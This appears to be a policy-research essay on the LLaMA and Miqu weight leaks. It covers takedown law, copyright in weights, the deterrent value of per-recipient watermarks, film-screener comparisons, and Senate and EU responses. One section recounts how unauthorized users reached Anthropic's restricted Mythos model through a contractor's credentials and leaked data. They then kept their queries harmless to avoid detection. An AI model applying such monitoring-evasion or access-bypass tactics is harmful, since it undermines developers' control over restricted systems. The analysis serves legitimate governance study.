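| A statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender may act for the owner | Given |

A takedown notice does not have to identify the leaker. It concerns a particular file at a particular address, and the website does not need to know how the file got out. Meta could have written the same notice on the same day whether or not it had found the leaker.

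Names become relevant if an uploader contests the removal by sending a counter-notice, which must include their real name, address and telephone number and their consent to the jurisdiction of a US federal court. The website then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner has gone to court. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* describes the same process. Anonymous uploaders would have to identify themselves to contest a removal, so the developer can usually expect the material to stay down.

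A copyright owner can also ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena that orders the website to identify an uploader. The owner must supply a copy of its takedown notice and a sworn declaration that it wants the name only to protect its rights. Mistral could have used this to find out what Hugging Face knew about the miqudev account, but it would have had to send a takedown notice first. Hugging Face might have had only a disposable email address.

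A per-recipient mark could have shown Mistral which customer had received the file, and a subpoena could have shown who had opened the account that posted it. If the account's email address had belonged to someone at that customer, the two together would have strongly supported Mensch's story about an employee. For LLaMA, a subpoena to GitHub would have identified only Presser, who was already giving interviews.

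Takedown procedures have little effect on torrents. They apply to companies that store, cache or link to material, not to the internet providers that carry traffic between people sharing a torrent. Copyright owners have also lost some leverage over those providers. Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) reports that the US Supreme Court limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement in the first half of the year.

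### Whether copyright covers weights

In its notices, Meta assumed that it owned a copyright in LLaMA's weights, which is doubtful. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds no settled precedent and considers protection unlikely, a view it bases on Henderson and Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025).

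Henderson and Lemley's main argument is about authorship. US copyright protects works that humans create, and the Copyright Office has said that a person must have exercised "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" its expression. Meta's engineers chose LLaMA's training data and methods, but a training algorithm set the billions of numbers in the file. Henderson and Lemley compare the engineers to someone who types a request into an image generator, whom the Office usually does not regard as the image's author. They also point out that copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation. Weights perform a function, as a machine part does, and it is hard to say what they express.

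The best argument that copyright protects model weights comes from ordinary software. Since a US appeals court ruled for Apple against Franklin, a rival computer maker, in 1983, copying a program's ones and zeros has counted as infringement even though people cannot read them. Someone who downloads LLaMA also copies the whole file. Henderson and Lemley reply that software starts as code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form.

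That seems right for the individual numbers, but a judge could still find the choice and arrangement of the training data creative enough for copyright. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats this as an open question. Henderson and Lemley call a related argument, that weights are a protected compilation of their training data, "an uphill battle". Their conclusion does not favour Meta, a former client whom Lemley defended in a copyright case.

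Mistral is French, so it might also have looked to European law, which has a separate right for databases. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* considers whether weights could qualify. It also discusses the argument that developers become authors by controlling the training, and the objection that weights are purely functional.

A separate question is whether a model's weights contain copies of its training works. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending copyright infringement lawsuits over generative AI and say the legality of many models may depend on the answer. They expect courts to find a copy inside a model only when the work is straightforward to extract. A ruling that a model contains copies could give authors a claim over LLaMA's weights, but it would not make Meta the owner of those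 weights.

A hidden mark would not have strengthened Meta's copyright claim, because showing that a file came from Meta does not show that Meta owns a copyright in it.

The weakness of the copyright claim didn't matter much for takedowns. The statute, as reproduced by Digital Law Online, requires the sender to swear only that it is authorized to act for the owner of a right that is "allegedly infringed". A sender that knowingly makes a false claim of infringement can be liable for damages, but a company that sincerely believes it owns its weights runs little risk. A website can ignore a notice, but it may then lose its protection from damages, which is a lot to risk for one user's upload.

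The weakness would have mattered a great deal in court, because the owner of an American work must register it with the Copyright Office before suing, and the Office has refused to register works that it thinks no human created. Meta might have failed to get a registration. If Presser had filed a counter-notice, Meta would have had to sue on a doubtful copyright or let the script return.

### Claims against a known leaker

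With the leaker's name, a developer could try claims that do not depend on copyright, the most direct being breach of contract. An approved researcher who posted LLaMA would have broken the terms they accepted to get it, while the people who downloaded the torrent had accepted no terms. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* (2026) calls contract the last real line of defence for weights, because copyright and trade-secret law fit them badly.

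Federal copyright law can override a state-law contract claim that is in substance a copyright claim, and Henderson and Lemley think this makes many model licences hard to enforce. They found that no developer had sued for damages or an injunction under its terms of use, although some had suspended accounts. Meta would also have struggled to quantify its loss, since it gave LLaMA away for free. Even if it had won, a researcher could hardly have paid damages for the model's worldwide spread.

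With Miqu, the customer company, rather than its employee, would normally have signed the contract. The company's name would therefore have been useful even without the employee's, because Mistral could hold the company to its promises. A per-recipient mark could have identified the company if Mistral did not already know which one it was.

Trade-secret law is the other main route. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists weights among the parts of an AI system that companies protect as trade secrets. But a company must show that it took reasonable steps to keep the secret. Meta could have pointed to its application form, its licence and its personal links, though the programme existed to share the model with outsiders. Mistral would have had to explain why its chief executive had told the public that the model was "distributed quite openly". The claim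 also works best against the person who broke a confidence, because someone who later finds the file on a public website has a much better defence.

Knowing the leaker's name might have helped most in the first few hours, when a court could have ordered them to stop sharing. Once other people hold every piece of the file between them, they can keep sharing it over BitTorrent without the leaker. Sending one full copy of LLaMA's 235 gigabytes would have taken the leaker about six hours at 11 megabytes per second, the speed at which the torrent was downloading on 4 March, or about 26 hours on a home connection that uploads 2.5 megabytes per second.

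In that time Meta would have had to notice the torrent, download one of the models, read the mark, find the applicant and persuade a judge to issue an order. Only reading the mark would have been quick. Meta took more than a day even to close a link that anyone could read in the script. The order would have come too late unless the leaker had a slow connection and Meta had been watching 4chan closely.

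There was more time to contain the Miqu leak, because the model was on Hugging Face for about two days before it attracted much attention. A call to the right customer on the first day might have persuaded the employee to delete it. But Hugging Face could also have deleted it at Mistral's request, without anyone identifying the leaker. Mistral would have had trouble, though, noticing a new upload whose page did not mention the company.

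Revoking access is simpler than suing, and it is the step that requires a name. If Meta had identified the applicant, it could have refused any further requests. That would have mattered only briefly, because Meta soon released Llama 2 for anyone to download. It could have mattered more for Mistral, which had newer models to protect. Knowing the source would have let Mistral stop supplying that one customer, instead of having to withhold models from everyone or risk another leak from the same source.

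### Removing derivatives

The case for marking is stronger once people start changing the model. A checksum identifies an exact copy, but it no longer matches after any conversion or fine-tuning. If a mark survived these changes, as some did in laboratory tests, a developer could use it to show that a renamed model came from its own. The developer could then send notices faster and answer an uploader who denied the connection. It could also scan new uploads automatically, since reading a mark takes minutes.

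An ownership mark would support takedown requests as well as a per-recipient mark, because a website only needs to know whose model it is hosting. The recipient's number would help further if a developer had to distinguish derivatives of the leaked copy from derivatives of properly issued ones. But LLaMA's licence did not allow researchers to publish complete derived models, so Meta could have objected to both on the same grounds.

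Most people who altered these models were also open about it and put "LLaMA" or "Miqu" in the names of their versions. Mistral could have found dozens of derivatives by searching for "miqu". Proof of origin is more useful against a company that quietly runs a leaked model inside a product, where there is no name to search for and no public file to compare.

Sending notices to people who can be found sometimes works. According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, the free-software project Heretic removed all its derivatives of Meta's Llama models in May 2026 after a firm acting for Meta contacted it. Techyon's account summarizes a Reddit post, so the details may be unreliable. If it is right, Meta needed only a way to reach the people running the project and did not need to know who had first received the weights. The project was also planning mirrors to make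 it less dependent on any one host.

Even a fast takedown misses the copies people have already saved. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* describes how, in April 2024, Microsoft withdrew WizardLM 2 within hours of its own researchers publishing it, because the team had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft controlled the original page and acted far faster than Meta did with LLaMA. A mark in each downloader's copy could have shown Microsoft whose copies were reappearing, but it could not have deleted them.

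## Evidence on whether traceable copies deter leaks

Takedown notices and lawsuits start after a leak, when other people already have the files. A per-recipient mark would do more good if it stopped someone from leaking.

### What a recipient has to believe

A mark can deter people only if they know or suspect that it exists, believe it will lead back to them, and expect to lose something they care about as a result. Meta's announcement of LLaMA did not mention tracing, so approved researchers had no particular reason to worry about it.

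If recipients know about a mark, a leaker can try to remove it. A developer could also falsely tell recipients that their copies are marked. This would deter them just as well until two of them compared checksums and found that their files were identical.

*Deterrence*, Nagin's review of research on crime and punishment, describes the risk of punishment as a series of conditional probabilities, such as the chance of arrest and then the chance of conviction after an arrest. A leaker faces a similar series. To use invented numbers, suppose a researcher puts the chance that the company finds the leaked copy at 90 per cent, that it can read the mark at 80 per cent, that it identifies the researcher and not a colleague at 50 per cent, and that it then punishes the person it identifies at 20 per cent. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 7 per cent. A mark that the company could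 always read would raise this only to 9 per cent, while doubling the chance that it punishes the person it identifies would raise it to 14 per cent. A better mark may therefore hardly change a leaker's calculation if the company rarely acts on the result.

Some leaks involve no such calculation. The file-sharing news site TorrentFreak traced several unreleased films to copies that people in the industry had put on the video site Vimeo. According to its article *‘Leaked’ Prerelease Films Were Shared on Vimeo by Industry Insiders*, one of the companies may have thought that its uploads were private. A warning about marks might have made these people more careful, but it could not have deterred them from a deliberate leak, because they weren't planning one.

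### Why two leaks cannot measure deterrence

The LLaMA leaker downloaded the model through a personal link and leaked it anyway. But they apparently didn't notice that the package contained the link, so they may never have thought about tracing. If they applied for access under a false name, they had little reason to fear being traced.

Miqu leaked even though, by Mensch's account, the copy was watermarked. He did not say whether Mistral had told its customers about the watermark, and the employee who leaked the copy might not have known even if their employer did. If the employee didn't know, the leak is not evidence about whether watermarks deter leaks.

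Even if both leakers had known that their copies were traceable, the two leaks would show only that tracing doesn't stop everyone. They can't show whether it deters nobody or nineteen out of twenty people who are tempted, because recipients who considered leaking and decided against it don't appear in any record. Measuring the effect would require comparing leak rates across a large number of marked and unmarked releases.

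Counting leaks would still understate the effect, because one leaker is enough to make a model public. If each of n recipients independently has a probability p of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table assumes that 1 recipient in 200 would leak an unmarked copy.

| | No one deterred | Half of leakers deterred | Nine in ten deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 recipients | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.25% |
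| 1,000 recipients | 99.3% | 91.8% | 39.4% |

Deterring half of the would-be leakers halves the risk of a leak among five recipients but barely reduces it among a thousand. Marking therefore works best as a deterrent when there are few recipients, which is also when the developer least needs it to identify the leaker.

### Research on punishment

Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), based on an earlier review by Nagin, calls certainty "vastly more powerful".

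Part of the case rests on how little longer sentences seem to achieve. Nagin picks out five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing, and three of them found no effect:

- Raphael and Ludwig studied a programme in Richmond, Virginia, that sent people with felony records to federal court for gun crimes, where sentences were much longer. Compared with similar cities, gun homicides showed no apparent response.
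- Lee and McCrary looked for a drop in offending in Florida at age 18, when adult penalties begin. The drop they found was tiny and could easily have been chance.
- Hjalmarsson found that when young men reached adulthood, their own estimates of the chance of jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points. There was no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.

Helland and Tabarrok did find a deterrent effect in California, where a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. People with two such convictions had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than similar people who had been tried for a second serious offence but convicted of a lesser one. Nagin notes that the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

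The fifth study is the most relevant to leaks. Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski ran a randomised trial of ways to make people pay overdue court fines, and found that the threat of imminent jail worked very well even when the stay would be short. Nagin infers that a mild penalty can deter people if it is likely and unpleasant. This suggests that a developer would deter more people by reliably cutting off leakers than by occasionally suing one for a huge sum.

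Nagin also thinks that informal consequences, such as disapproval from friends and loss of social and economic standing, may be far worse than the formal penalty, and that an arrest alone can cause them. This applies fairly well to leaks. Academics who applied for LLaMA under their own names and employees of Mistral's customers had professional reputations that exposure could have damaged without any court case.

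Other parts of the research apply less well to model leaks. Nagin recommends raising the certainty of being caught by making police more visible in places with a lot of crime, but a mark in the weights is invisible, so recipients have to take the developer's word that it exists. Most of the studies also concern ordinary crime, where people may learn the odds of being caught from their own arrests or their friends'. Someone who leaks a model will probably do it only once and may never have heard of anyone getting caught. A leaker who believes that models should be public might accept being exposed, and a hobbyist who sees the leak as harmless fun might not think about the risk at all.

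Researchers disagree about how much the speed of punishment matters for deterrence. An NSI (2024) paper on perceived risk ranks it second, after the likelihood of punishment and before severity. Nagin points out that speed is hard to measure and that its effect is unclear even in theory, since some people would rather get a punishment over with.

### Marked films

The closest real-world comparison is to film studios, which for two decades have marked the screeners they send to awards voters. The Center for AI Safety drew this comparison after the LLaMA leak.

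In an early success in 2004, investigators used a new watermark to identify the individual tapes behind seven Oscar-nominated films that had appeared online. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, most of the tapes belonged to Carmine Caridi, an actor who had been an Academy member for about 22 years. For at least three years, Caridi had passed about 60 films a year to an acquaintance, Russell Sprague, who the department says copied the tapes and made illegal DVDs. The watermark identified Caridi as the recipient, and investigators then had to find Sprague.

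The Academy expelled a member and voted to keep the name confidential, but Today reported that FBI officials had said Caridi admitted sending the tapes. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that Caridi also had to pay Sony and Warner Bros. more than $600,000 in damages.

Leaks continued anyway. Boing Boing (2006) found *Syriana*, *Memoirs of a Geisha* and two other awards contenders on BitTorrent, still showing the studios' identifying codes. In 2009, studios sent voters screeners of 20 of the 26 nominated films, and TorrentFreak reported that only a handful had not leaked.

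Screener leaks declined later. The writer Andy Baio has tracked Oscar leaks since the early 2000s. The share of films that leaked as screeners was 89 per cent in 2003 and 2004, according to Techdirt's *Analysis Of Pirated Oscar Movies Shows They're Almost All Available... In HD* (2015), though TorrentFreak has put the early figure at 100 per cent. By 2010 it had fallen to 41 per cent (14 of 34 films), although voters had received screeners of 30 of the 34. It was 38 per cent in 2011 and 33 per cent in 2015. Only three nominated films leaked as screeners in 2022, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirated Oscar Screeners Have Become a Rare Breed*.

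Baio's figures fit more than one explanation. *Pirating the 2011 Oscars* (2011), a blog post presenting that year's count, gives the best support for deterrence, judging that watermarks and prosecutions "almost certainly contributed" to the decline. But in 2010, SlashFilm's *Fewer Oscar Screeners Leaked Online This Year Than EVER Before* saw no sign that studios were policing voters any better, and asked readers for ideas.

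Changes in the film business probably explain more of the decline than watermarks do. Studios were sending most screeners on DVD when pirates could already get high-definition copies elsewhere, and only 13 per cent of the screeners that one voter received in 2015 were in high definition. Later, films reached streaming services much sooner after their premieres, or on the same day, so pirates had less use for screeners. In 2022, 88 per cent of the nominated films had already leaked in high quality from other sources. The decline also began several years after Caridi's expulsion, and it should have started sooner if watermarks were the main cause.

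Like the two model leaks, the film figures don't show how many recipients marking deterred. A film counts as leaked if a single voter's copy gets out, so the number of people leaking could have fallen sharply after 2004 without much change in the percentage of films leaked. A few pirates can also strongly affect the totals. TorrentFreak's *All Oscar Contenders Leaked on Pirate Sites, Again* (2018) attributed most of that year's screener leaks to one group, Hive-CM8.

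Arrests may have reduced leaks more than watermarks did. There were no notable screener leaks for a year after police acted against EVO, a group known for them, and TorrentFreak's *UNC3T and INTERPOL Awarded for Taking Down Piracy Group EVO* suggested that other groups and their sources might have been "spooked". The arrests also removed the people releasing the films, which would have reduced leaks even if nobody else was deterred. The lull ended in January 2025, when screeners of *September 5* and *Nickel Boys* appeared within minutes of each other, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirates Surprise as Oscar-Nominated Movie Screeners Leak Online Again* (2025).

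Oscar screeners resemble gated models in that a company gives a valuable file to people it has chosen, and some of them pass it on without expecting payment. But Oscar voters receive new films every year and can lose that privilege, so the threat of losing access should deter them more than a researcher who needed LLaMA only once. Mistral's customers presumably wanted its newer models, so they had more to lose than Meta's applicants.

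### The Mythos access in April 2026

A recent case involved credentials rather than leaked weights. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give a limited number of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit software flaws so well. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group from a private online forum had started using the model on the day of the announcement.

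The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had access credentials, which the group combined with information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI training company, to guess the model's web address. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

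*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes only access to the model, despite the word "leaked" in its title. The group used Mythos on someone else's servers and did not obtain a copy that it could run or share. Anthropic could end that access, but Meta and Mistral could not end access to their weights once they were public.

Login credentials normally belong to a particular person or company, so the contractor's employee risked being identified, much as someone with a marked copy would. That risk did not stop the group from using Mythos, but it evidently changed how they used it. They avoided cybersecurity questions and asked for harmless things such as simple websites, which Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes as a way to keep Anthropic from noticing. Bloomberg's source asked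 for anonymity for fear of reprisal.

The same thing could happen with marks. A recipient who learns that copies are marked may disguise the file before posting it, so the threat would deter casual leakers but not careful ones. The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story, so a traceable login had not led to quick detection either. Like the link in the LLaMA torrent, the login was useful only if somebody checked it.

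David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a breach "was bound to happen", because thousands of people probably had access across the companies involved. With so many people, a threat that deters most of them still leaves a high chance that one will ignore it, as in the second row of the table above.

### Whether a public example would have stopped the Miqu leak

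Perhaps neither leak tested deterrence properly, because nobody had yet seen a model leaker get caught. Meta did not publicly name anyone after LLaMA leaked, and when an employee leaked Mistral's files ten months later, the LLaMA leaker had faced no known consequences. If Meta had named and punished that person, the employee might have decided not to leak the files. Both leaks passed through 4chan, so the news would probably have reached potential leakers.

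This argument is reasonable and fits Nagin's findings, because a public case would have made getting caught seem more likely and shown the consequences. If Meta did deal with the leaker privately, it would have lost this benefit, because a penalty can't deter people who don't hear about it.

Caridi's case is a reason for caution about deterrence. The watermark worked, the press named him, and the penalty was large, yet most screeners were still leaking five years later. The example may nevertheless have deterred many voters without stopping the last few. It is also harder to predict whether punishing a LLaMA leaker would have prevented the Miqu leak, because an employee who leaks a supplier's confidential files already risks losing their job. If that didn't worry the employee, Meta punishing a university researcher they didn't know might not have either.

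Meta would also have needed to be sure who leaked the weights before making a public example of anyone. If it had publicly accused a researcher whose account had been stolen, others would have come to fear the approval process more than leaking.

Mistral had an easier option that didn't depend on Meta. It could have told each customer, and asked them to tell their staff, that their copies carried a number unique to that customer and that a leak would end their access to newer models. Deterring even one person would have mattered most if Mistral really had only a few customers. Mensch did not say in his post whether Mistral gave such a warning.

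## Letters, laws and official reports after the leaks

Identifying a leaker might also have mattered to lawmakers, who in 2023 were starting to ask whether companies should let people download powerful AI models. Two US senators wrote to Meta about LLaMA three months after it leaked. Miqu seems to have drawn no official response, although it appeared a week before EU governments approved the bloc's AI law.

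### The senators' questions

On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and gave him nine days to reply. They were the senior members of a Senate subcommittee that was holding hearings on AI.

The Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) put the word "leak" in quotation marks in its letter. The senators accepted that open models help researchers find flaws and that they also keep a few big companies from controlling the field. But they said Meta should have expected LLaMA to spread, given the "seemingly minimal protections" around the release. They noted that Meta called the release a leak while its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that open models were key to the company's commercial success.

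The letter contains nine numbered questions, two of which have further parts, making fifteen in all. The table sorts them by what a per-recipient mark would have added to Meta's answers.

| What the senators asked about | What marked weights would have added |
|---|---|
| Technical and administrative safeguards against public spread (1b) | Another safeguard to list beside the personal links |
| Other security measures that Meta had considered (1e) | Nothing, unless Meta had considered marking and decided against it |
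| Steps to limit the damage and to track LLaMA's distribution, repurposing and end use (2, 2a) | Some help in recognising altered copies |
| Changes to Meta's sharing policies since the leak (4) | A change that Meta could have announced |
| How many researchers Meta approved, and how it vetted them (1a) | Nothing, because the answer was in Meta's application records |
| Risk assessments, the people consulted, and how Meta weighed risks against benefits (1, 1c, 1d, 7) | Nothing |
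| Steps to stop people abusing the model (3) | Nothing |
| Alternatives such as running the model on Meta's own servers, and when to withhold a model altogether (5, 6) | Nothing |
| Use of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp users' data (8, 9) | Nothing |

Marking would have been relevant to at most five of the senators' fifteen questions, and would not have fully answered any of them. Question 1b was about safeguards "to prevent the public dissemination of the model". A mark doesn't prevent copying, though it might deter some recipients. Even without marking, Meta could have told the senators that it gave each researcher a personal link, but that would have invited them to ask whose link was in the torrent.

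Question 2a was about misuse, including fraud and spam aimed at people on Meta's own platforms. On those platforms, Meta would see only the spammer's messages, and a mark in the weights does not show up in ordinary text. Even if Meta had obtained the spammer's model and read the mark, it would have identified only the leaker's copy, which everyone who used the torrent had.

The senators did not ask who leaked the model or whether Meta had tried to find out. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, which would have shown how many suspects there were, but they asked alongside a question about Meta's vetting criteria, so they probably wanted to know how careful Meta had been. The closest they came was requesting documents such as takedown notices and cease-and-desist letters, which would have included any such letter Meta had sent to the leaker.

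The senators may not have known about the download link, although shawwn's account had been public since March. More likely, they thought it didn't matter much, because they held Meta responsible for handing out the files. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), a press release from Senator Hawley's office, also described the company's vetting and safeguards as apparently minimal.

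Giving the senators a name could even have made things worse for Meta. It would have shown either that Meta had approved a real researcher who broke the terms within about a day, or that its vetting had failed at the more basic task of catching a false name.

### Meta's response and the objections to the letter

Meta does not appear to have published a written reply. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment but told staff at a company meeting that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach" to AI research.

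That week Zuckerberg also told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Meta had shared LLaMA with so many researchers that "it did leave the building", and that reputable companies were generally respecting the ban on commercial use. When Fridman asked what Meta had learned for the next release, Zuckerberg talked about making models safer with ideas from outside developers. He did not mention vetting, tracing or the person responsible.

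Supporters of open models didn't blame the leaker either, and defended the release itself in objections that VentureBeat collected. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, did not consider it an unacceptable risk, because LLaMA was much smaller than the largest closed models and not dramatically bigger than one that volunteers had already published. He also noted that an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates had just released Falcon, a better model with 40 billion weights, so LLaMA's release had made little difference to how widely such models spread.

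Manning's argument is stronger for June than for March. Falcon was new when he wrote, so it shows LLaMA's lead over other downloadable models was short. Developers who rushed to use the leaked files in March evidently did not think the existing models were good enough. But if an equivalent was only a few months away, a mark that somehow prevented the leak would have delayed them only until then.

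Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was recreating LLaMA's training data to build open models, called the letter a "misguided attempt at limiting access to a new technology". He said that spammers had much cheaper ways to write spam and compared language models to programming languages, which society doesn't restrict even though some people write harmful programs with them. Prakash had a commercial interest in open models, but his project also shows that LLaMA would have had open imitators even if nobody had leaked it.

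Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute think tank, worried that lawmakers could restrict open models by pressuring the companies that host them, without passing a law. Like a takedown notice, such pressure would not require identifying the leaker. Other critics suspected that OpenAI or Microsoft was behind the letter, but VentureBeat quoted no evidence of this.

### The move to Llama 2

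About a week after the letter, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* cited a report that Meta planned to let businesses use the next version. The senators had asked whether Meta would consider keeping its models on its own servers, but six weeks after the letter, on 18 July, Meta (2023) released Llama 2 for others to run, "free for research and commercial use", and also offered it through Microsoft, Amazon and Hugging Face.

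*How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) describes how the company reached that decision. Meta required approval for access to LLaMA because of the reaction to Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts. It had openly released Galactica in November 2022 and shut it down after three days of criticism because the model invented research papers and wrote offensive answers. LeCun said that Meta limited access to LLaMA because people "threw vitriol at our face" the last time.

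Meta's leaders learned from the leak how many people wanted the model. LeCun told Goldman that the demand surprised them, and that people wrote to them saying Meta had to make the technology open. The leaders held weekly calls about what to do with the next version. LeCun and Joelle Pineau argued that an open release would improve the model faster and at lower cost. Other executives asked how Meta could ever charge for something people were used to getting for free, and what would happen legally if someone used it for hacking. Zuckerberg made the final decision.

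In Goldman's account, neither side's arguments depended on who had leaked the first model. The executives spoke in late 2024, after Llama had become a success, and may have made the decision sound more far-sighted than it was. But the arguments are ones you would expect within a company in Meta's position.

Identifying the leaker would arguably have mattered. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that the attempt to keep LLaMA restricted "felt a bit like Swiss cheese". If Meta had traced the leak to one applicant and found that everyone else had kept to the terms, its cautious executives could have argued for keeping the approval process and tightening it with stricter identity checks, links that expired sooner and a mark in every copy.

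The numbers make it hard to believe that this would have worked. Meta said in July that it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA. It did not say how many it had approved, but at the approval rate for OPT-175B, its previous large gated model, the total would be about 15,000. Take the earlier assumption that 1 recipient in 200 would leak an unmarked copy, and suppose that marking deters nine out of ten of them. The chance of at least one leak is then

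1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%

Even if only 1 recipient in 5,000 would leak an unmarked copy, the chance of a leak with marking would still be about 26 per cent. To keep the weights private, Meta would have needed a much smaller programme, which would have excluded most of the people whose interest had impressed its leaders.

The leaker's identity could have mattered more if the leaker had worked for a hostile government or a criminal group. That would have supported the senators' fears about misuse and made an open Llama 2 harder to defend. If the leaker was an ordinary student or hobbyist, knowing this would have supported the view that restricting access to a model like this was pointless. Meta might have known what kind of person it was, but the public didn't.

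Llama 2 also removed most of the reason to mark copies. Anyone can get the weights by accepting a licence, and several companies distribute them, so a recipient has little to leak that others can't already get.

### Tracing at the July 2023 hearing

A week after the Llama 2 release, Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee questioned three AI experts: Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to the official U.S. Senate record, *Senate Hearing 118-108*, Blumenthal recalled the letter to Meta but did not mention a reply. He said that the first LLaMA "was leaked or it was somehow made known", and that business decisions might be driving Meta's choices. The senators and witnesses still treated how the files had got out as a side issue.

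At the hearing, Amodei suggested watermarking AI-generated content so that people could recognise it, according to the Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*. The hearing did not cover watermarks as a way to trace copies of a model.

Russell says in the Tech Policy Press transcript, *Senate Hearing on Principles for AI Regulation*, that it should be possible to trace harmful output back to the model that produced it, and then to where that model came from. The first step is difficult with leaked weights, because the people running them can leave out any watermark in the text. If investigators had the model, a mark in its weights could help with the second step, and a per-recipient mark would also identify who had received that copy.

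That extra name could matter for liability, which Russell raised next. He compared releasing an open model to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets, and said a warning label would not excuse the seller if somebody made a bomb. A gated release that leaks is more like selling uranium to licensed laboratories, one of which passes it on. A per-recipient mark would identify the laboratory, and the seller could argue that the laboratory was partly to blame. The senators' letter suggests they would not have accepted this as a full defence, since they thought Meta should have foreseen the leak.

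Amodei and Bengio concentrated on what happens before a release. Bengio wanted the government to define which systems are dangerous and have them carefully evaluated before release. Amodei pointed out that a company can change a model or cut off an abusive user only while it controls the model. A company loses that control in a leak just as it does in an open release.

Another of Blumenthal's proposals, a reporting requirement for AI companies, would have revealed more about both leaks than a mark. He noted that the aviation industry has to report accidents and incidents, while an AI company could keep a serious failure "entirely undisclosed". All three witnesses supported a reporting requirement, though they were discussing failures of AI systems in general, not leaked weights. If such a rule had covered leaks and required companies to report what they had found, Meta would have had to say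 whether it had matched the link to an applicant, and Mistral whether its watermark differed between customers and had helped find the employee.

A rule requiring marking would have been harder to write in July 2023, before Fernandez and colleagues had published their method. Lawmakers could have required developers to attempt marking, but could not have required that it work.

### Miqu and the EU AI Act

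Miqu leaked too late to have much influence on the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on 8 December 2023, seven weeks before miqudev uploaded the first file. The member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024, two days after Mensch confirmed the leak. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* cites a source who said there were few last-minute changes.

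France had been one of the countries pushing for looser rules. Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) reports that France finally dropped its objections that the copyright transparency rule was too broad and that the threshold for treating a general-purpose model as a "systemic risk" was too low. Neither objection concerned leaks or how a developer shares weights with its customers.

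Mistral was prominent in these negotiations. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, it lobbied privately for exemptions and warned that strict laws would make it harder for European start-ups to compete with American giants. Some lawmakers questioned its motives in late February because of its new deal with Microsoft. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had overseen the drafting, said the deal showed it had been right not to weaken the safety rules for the most powerful models.

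There is no sign that any official cited the Miqu leak, though critics could also have used it, since Mistral was asking for lighter regulation and had just lost control of a model it had given to customers. Mistral was publishing other models for anyone to download, so it would have been hard to argue that leaking had made an old model built on Llama 2 dangerous.

Naming the customer could have had consequences under existing rules, though it would not have changed a law that negotiators had already settled. If the customer was a bank, for example, its regulators might have questioned its security and asked how an employee could take a supplier's confidential files and post them online. Mistral would have had its own reasons not to prompt such questions.
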